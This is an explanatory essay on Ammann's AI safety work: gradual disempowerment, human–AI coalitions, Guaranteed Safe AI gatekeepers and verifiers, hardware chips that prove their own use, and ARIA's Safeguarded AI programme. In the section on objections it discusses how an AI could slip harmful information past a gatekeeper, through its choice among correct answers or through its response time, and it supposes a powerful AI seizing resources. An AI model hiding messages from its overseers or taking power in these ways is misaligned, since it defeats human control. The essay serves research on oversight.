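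People could lose control of most of the economy while getting richer. If the economy grew tenfold and the share that people controlled fell from all of it to a fifth, they would still have twice as much as before. The paper's term for this is relative disempowerment. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities.

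States similarly depend on people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and listen to them. That reason would be much weaker if the government relied on taxes on AI profits instead. AI systems could also come to produce most of what people read and watch, and provide some of their companionship. Ammann's concern about value change would then apply to a whole society.

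Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Voters might demand laws to protect human jobs, but the companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of those profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. If they succeeded, they would have more to spend. A state might also use AI to influence its citizens, making it harder for them to organise against the state. Making each AI system obey its owner would not solve this, because the owners would still be competing with one another. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

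This is an argument, not an experiment. The spending and wage figures show how much today's economy depends on people, but not what would happen if that dependence ended. The most doubtful step is probably the inference that people who are no longer needed would become powerless. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, so a government can stay accountable to citizens when much of its money comes from elsewhere. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegians of working age have jobs, so its example is only weak evidence about a country whose government needs neither its people's taxes nor their labour.

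Petr Jedlička raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique from the Czech Academy of Sciences. He thinks gradual scenarios like this one are too technologically deterministic, because in them technology develops, society merely adjusts, and feedback only makes matters worse. He expects people to push back, and expects their beliefs about AI to matter as much as what it does. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it long before it could do so. Countries may also adopt AI at different speeds, and some people may grow attached to it while others resent being pushed to use it. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause by anticipating very advanced AI, whether or not it ever arrives.

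The charge that the paper includes only harmful feedback is a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and regulation, though mainly to explain why these would stop working. They would presumably answer Jedlička that anyone who resists will lose ground to those who don't. This is convincing for a company, which can go bankrupt within a few years, but less so for a large country, which could restrict AI, accept slower growth and last for decades. Jedlička therefore gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or unopposed, but less reason to think it would end well, since a violent struggle over AI could also leave most people with little influence.

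### Coalitions of people and AI

Ammann has also worked on what a good outcome might look like after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. In June 2025 she and her colleagues announced a workshop on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria", or ways of organising society that could last once such AI exists. That August they published a summary of their workshop on post-AGI outcomes.

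Ammann gave her own answer in January 2026, in an interview with the Future of Life Institute and, twelve days later, in an essay, *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*. She wrote the essay with substantial help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 and called it an early draft. In both pieces she assumes a slow takeoff, in which AI improves quickly but without one great leap that leaves a single company, country or AI system in charge, and she wants to avoid two opposite failures. One is domination, where somebody gets far enough ahead to impose their will on everyone else. The other, called chaos in the interview and competitive erosion in the essay, is where nobody is in charge and competition gradually removes whatever doesn't help people compete. Gradual disempowerment is her example of erosion.

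Her solution is for people and AI systems to form coalitions that benefit every member. Many agreements that would benefit everyone never happen because finding the other parties, working out what everyone wants, negotiating and checking that people keep their word take too much time and money. For example, a factory's noise might bother 10,000 residents, each willing to pay £20 for quiet. Quieter machines would cost £50,000, or £5 per resident. If arranging the deal also took £30 worth of each resident's time and effort, it wouldn't happen. If AI representatives could arrange it for £1 per resident, each resident would gain £14 and the factory would lose nothing. Ammann hopes AI can greatly reduce these obstacles, which economists call transaction costs.

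Besides representatives, people would need better ways to establish facts and work out what they want, and secure hardware and sensors to show whether others were keeping an agreement. They would also need scalable oversight, meaning methods for checking AI work that is too extensive or difficult for people to check unaided. Coalitions with these tools could fund resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting new diseases early and writing software that is much harder to attack. Ammann's interview also covers secure code and formal guarantees, and she has given a talk for the Foresight Institute called *Building Resilience for the Age of Intelligence*.

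A very capable AI system might prefer to take what it wants rather than cooperate. Ammann thinks alignment is part of the answer, and adds several reasons why even a powerful system might cooperate. Trade with a large coalition would be valuable, attacking a well-defended one would mean losses, and there are vast uncontested resources elsewhere in the universe. A system that wanted to build a more capable successor would also face its own alignment problem, which might make it cautious. One reader was unconvinced by the point about space, arguing that algae spread into everything they can reach, including contested patches, even when there is open water nearby.

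Much depends on whether defence is generally easier than attack. Ammann guesses that it is, and says people should act as if it were, because otherwise there may not be much anyone can do. That doesn't quite follow, because one commenter on the essay listed things people could still do where attack is easy, including preventing certain technologies, agreeing on mutual restraint and empowering a central authority to keep the peace. Someone who expected attack to be easier might well prioritise those measures.

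The bigger difficulty is that people may have little to bargain with. Ammann acknowledges that trade usually benefits those who already have more, but thinks this may be acceptable if everyone's wealth is growing fast. If Alice has two units of wealth, Bob has one and both double every year, Bob is always one year behind Alice. This works only if Bob owns something that keeps growing. Most people's main asset is their labour, and *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Ammann co-wrote, argues that AI could make it nearly worthless. Even with an excellent AI negotiator, they could then have little to offer. A commenter similarly objected that the essay ignores the "intelligence curse", the idea that governments and companies will stop investing in people once AI earns their money for them. The proposal probably needs some guarantee that people will keep a share of the wealth, which easier bargaining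 would not provide.

Another reader pointed out that people first need to find others they can make a deal with. Ammann agreed and said she was working on a research and development programme for the technology her plan would need.

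## From Technical Specialist to Programme Director at ARIA

Ammann joined ARIA in 2024, after davidad encouraged her to apply. Technical Specialists there work with a Programme Director from a programme's initial design onwards. They help choose the research questions, assess proposals and guide technical strategy, according to ARIA's *Introducing our Technical Specialists* (2025). Ammann's role was probably larger than the title suggests, since ARIA later wrote that she had "effectively been running" Safeguarded AI alongside davidad.

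Ammann had already helped to set out the idea behind the programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., May 2024) described a family of approaches that would give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. She is the tenth of its 17 authors, with PIBBSS as her affiliation.

### The gatekeeper

AI companies mostly check their systems by testing them. Tests can reveal a fault, but they can't show that no faults remain. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Their alternative needs three components:

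- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the system's output meets the specification if the world model is right.

ARIA originally planned to build these into a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI system and the world. The gatekeeper would let an output through only if its proof passed the check, so nobody would have to trust the AI system or understand how it works inside.

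Balancing an electricity grid is one of the uses ARIA has in mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system plans the next half hour on a national grid. According to the world model, demand will be at most 33 gigawatts, wind farms will supply at least 4, and at most one large 1-gigawatt power station might fail. The specification requires that supply never fall short of demand. In the worst case the model allows, the power stations other than wind farms must supply 29 gigawatts after losing 1, so a safe plan needs 30 gigawatts from them. The AI system first proposes a cheaper plan with 29.5, which would work on most days, but the verifier rejects it. A second plan, with 30.5, passes. If no plan passed, a simpler backup controller would run the grid.

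Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the grid model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any five-minute step. A day contains 288 steps, so a one-day proof holds with a probability of at least 97%. For a 30-day proof, that lower bound falls to 42%. This is a good reason to verify a system for a short period and check the model against fresh data before continuing.

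### Objections and replies

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (January 2025) answered critics of this approach, particularly Andrew Dickson, who had written an essay on the limits of formal verification, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had given a talk called "Formal Verification is Overrated". She argued that the approach deserved serious investment, not that it would definitely work.

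Some of the criticism was inaccurate. Dickson wrote that advocates were promising failure rates of 0%, but Agustín Martínez Suñé, now the programme's Science + Technology Lead, replied that a specification can itself allow a small probability of harm.

Dickson mainly objected that proving something about a model doesn't prove it about the world. Engineers had verified that the software on NASA's Perseverance lander would run correctly, but nobody had proved that the lander would land safely on Mars, and a defective transistor could still have ruined the mission. Ammann replied that a world model has to be sound, meaning that everything in it must be true, but it doesn't have to be complete or exact. "Demand will be at most 33 gigawatts" can be true even if nobody knows what demand will be. She would also have a monitor compare the real system with the model and switch to a backup controller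 if they diverged.

This reply works well for a grid, because its operators have decades of records. But someone still has to establish that 33 gigawatts is the limit, and a proof can't do that. A very cautious limit, such as 50 gigawatts, would make the model safer, but the operator would have to pay for many power stations it never uses. Hatfield-Dodds doubted that anyone could find limits that were both true and tight enough to be useful. He added that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems unfair, because the guarantee always depended on the model being right, which is what the monitor checks.

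Some early evidence on this comes from one of the programme's teams, HASH, a start-up that is modelling medicine supply chains. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), the start-up's leaders said company data is often messy or incomplete, and that much of the important knowledge exists only in experts' heads. A process that looks like 10 steps may have 50, with 20 branches. HASH can interview the experts and add the branches it finds, but a proof could still fail in practice because of a branch nobody mentioned.

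Another objection is that safety is too hard to specify. Ammann answered that engineers only have to say which states a particular system must avoid, which is much easier than describing everything people value. They can also verify just that the backup controller could still rescue the system from wherever the AI system takes it, which is simpler than verifying safety because it requires looking only a few steps ahead. Again this is convincing for a grid, but Ammann conceded that it would not work for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. One commenter asked how anybody could write a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI system to exploit it, and her post does not solve that problem.

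It does cover the related danger that an AI system could hide harmful information in a correct answer. Ammann proposed requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. But most practical problems have many good answers. If 1,024 plans for the grid are safe, the choice among them can carry 10 bits. Ammann suggested limiting the amount of information in such cases, which reduces the danger without removing it. A reader pointed out that the system might also send signals through its response time.

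Whether proofs could scale to large systems depended mostly on AI progress. In January 2025 Ammann cited a rise from 26% to 63% in one year on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems. She had stronger evidence by the time she wrote *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), an open letter to the Society for Technological Advancement. On a benchmark of more than 12,000 software specifications, off-the-shelf models had produced verified code for 82% of tasks in one proof language, but only 27% in another. A separate team had used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

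Ammann has been largely right about proofs, but Dickson had already granted that AI would probably help with those. He thought writing the model and the specification was harder, and the benchmark supplied the specifications. Ammann hoped AI assistants would speed up that work too, by drafting parts of a model and finding counterexamples for people to examine. She wrote in her 2026 letter that getting specifications right for real systems "remains genuinely hard", so this part of Dickson's objection still stands.

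Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates argue the approach is feasible for well-understood, closed systems, but important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Ammann's best answer is that narrow applications can reduce large risks. Verified software in power grids and water systems would limit the damage that a criminal or a rogue AI system could do. This is a good reason to fund the work, but protecting infrastructure is a different aim from putting a gatekeeper around the AI system itself.

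### Chips that can prove how they are used

Dickson also asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them was the one described in the proof. Ammann pointed to cryptographic authentication backed by secure hardware, which she was already working on with davidad. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) develops davidad's concept for AI chips that can prove facts about their own use. Petrie and Aarne wrote the report with Ammann and davidad, and ARIA commissioned it.

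The proposed design was intended mainly for agreements between states. Two countries might both be willing to limit the computing power they use to train AI, but only if each could check on the other without exposing its own secrets. In the design, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor. Data going to and from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can sign statements about that chip's work with a secret key. Many devices can combine their records, so that a data centre can prove its training run stayed below a limit without revealing exactly how much computing power it used. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its key and can no longer sign anything. Its owners could also set it to enforce rules, for example by refusing to run unless it regularly receives an update that several states have approved.

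Using a simple game-theory model, Petrie and colleagues found that states would keep to such an agreement if cheating gave at most a 75% chance of winning the race, the race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was not much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance of power. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If the agreement is worth 1, winning 1.5, and losing or catastrophe nothing, then cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is close to break-even. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 1% would have a clear reason to cheat.

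The authors state several limitations:

- The technology could take several years to develop, and early versions may be less secure.
- It would cover only the largest AI projects, since some people will always have access to other chips.
- A device can't know what someone intends to do with a result. The same computation finds a software flaw whether its owner wants to repair it or exploit it.
- A country that makes its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing ones without the device.
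- A worldwide system for controlling computing could be abused. The authors suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, or using the devices only to verify claims.

Time may be the most serious of these. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the series, Petrie and Aarne (2025) wanted the devices ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they estimated that new chips with the device built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, which means the end of 2028 at the earliest, even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025. They therefore also considered adding parts to existing chips or changing their software, which is faster but generally easier to defeat.

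In August 2025, Ammann and Dalrymple made the case for hardware-based verification to American policymakers in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They wrote it in a personal capacity, not on behalf of ARIA. They compared AI to used cars before the odometer, when buyers had no good way to tell how far a car had been driven. They proposed a three-year public programme costing about $30 million, because they doubted that companies would develop the technology in time on their own. The programme would aim to build a working prototype, which industry would then turn into a product. They acknowledged that training compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but discussed possible abuse much less than the April report had.

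New chips may not always be necessary. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, found that states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would require major investment. Petrie and colleagues accept that simpler methods might suffice if the main states trusted each other enough. The case for the new hardware is therefore strongest when an agreement is between rivals with a lot to hide.

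### Two changes of course

Safeguarded AI originally had three technical areas. Area 1 would build the mathematical language and software for world models, specifications and proofs. Area 2 would develop specialised AI systems that could use these tools, and Area 3 would try the whole approach in real industries. Area 3 had nine research teams by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

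ARIA dropped the original Area 2 in late 2025, shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay a team to develop. He told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no applicants, and the technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work, almost a third of the programme's budget, to the tools in Area 1.

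ARIA then moved the main focus of the original Area 3 to cybersecurity. It cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as grids and supply chains, but let the existing projects finish. ARIA said that rapid progress had disproved its assumption that high-risk "dual-use" AI, which can do both good and harm, might not become openly available. The assumption mattered because, if people can use dangerous models directly, a gatekeeper protects only those who choose to go through it.

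Ammann later gave another reason, that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. Verified software does not depend on such an agreement, since a secure firewall can keep out an attacker even if the attacker's AI system has no safeguards. The programme therefore came to rely on the argument Ammann had made to her critics in January 2025, that securing critical systems is worthwhile even if the most powerful AI systems remain unsafe. It largely set aside the original hope of controlling those systems.

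### Programme Director

Ammann took over between early January and the end of April 2026. On 30 April, ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) said that davidad had recently handed over to her after almost three years in charge. He stayed on as Technical Advisor.

In May she published a new thesis for the programme, which is due to end in late 2027. The programme now has two technical areas. Area 1 still covers tooling, and Area 2 now covers applications, formerly Area 3. The tools are meant to let large groups of AI agents write and verify software, hardware designs and control systems. One planned component is a database that can reject new entries that lack a valid proof. Many agents could then work at once without anyone having to trust what they add, although people would still need to examine the specifications and assumptions.

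Ammann's thesis also relies on the fact that a mathematical certificate can be much easier to check than to find. To show that a machine will settle down after a disturbance, for example, an engineer can look for a quantity that keeps falling until the machine is at rest, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Finding such a quantity may be very hard, but an AI system can do the search, and a small, trusted program can check the result.

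Ammann chose cybersecurity as the first application because AI has become good at finding flaws in software. In her 2026 letter, she mentions one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing. Defenders can use AI to find flaws too, but they also have to install the fixes, which gives attackers time. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. In a programme run by the US agency DARPA from 2012 to 2017, expert attackers failed to break verified flight-control software, including that of a manned helicopter.

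The obstacle has been the amount of work verification takes. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a program of a million lines would need about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, since the effort has tended to grow faster than the size of the code. The programme is testing how far AI can reduce that effort.

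ARIA opened a £20 million call for proposals in May 2026 and has since chosen eight projects, which will receive £22 million. ARIA says they range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call specified eight-week sprints, with an independent team attacking the software in each one, so weak claims should be exposed fairly quickly. ARIA is still accepting proposals. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity* gave 31 October 2026 as the next cut-off, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team.

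ARIA has announced aims for the eight projects but no results. The programme's completed work is mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks several of the mathematical theory projects as closed and others as active. HASH has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses, but in June 2026 it still described real-world application as a goal for the coming year. The new thesis describes hopes for benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year from mature applications, and an expectation that the most important ones will come from other people after the programme ends.
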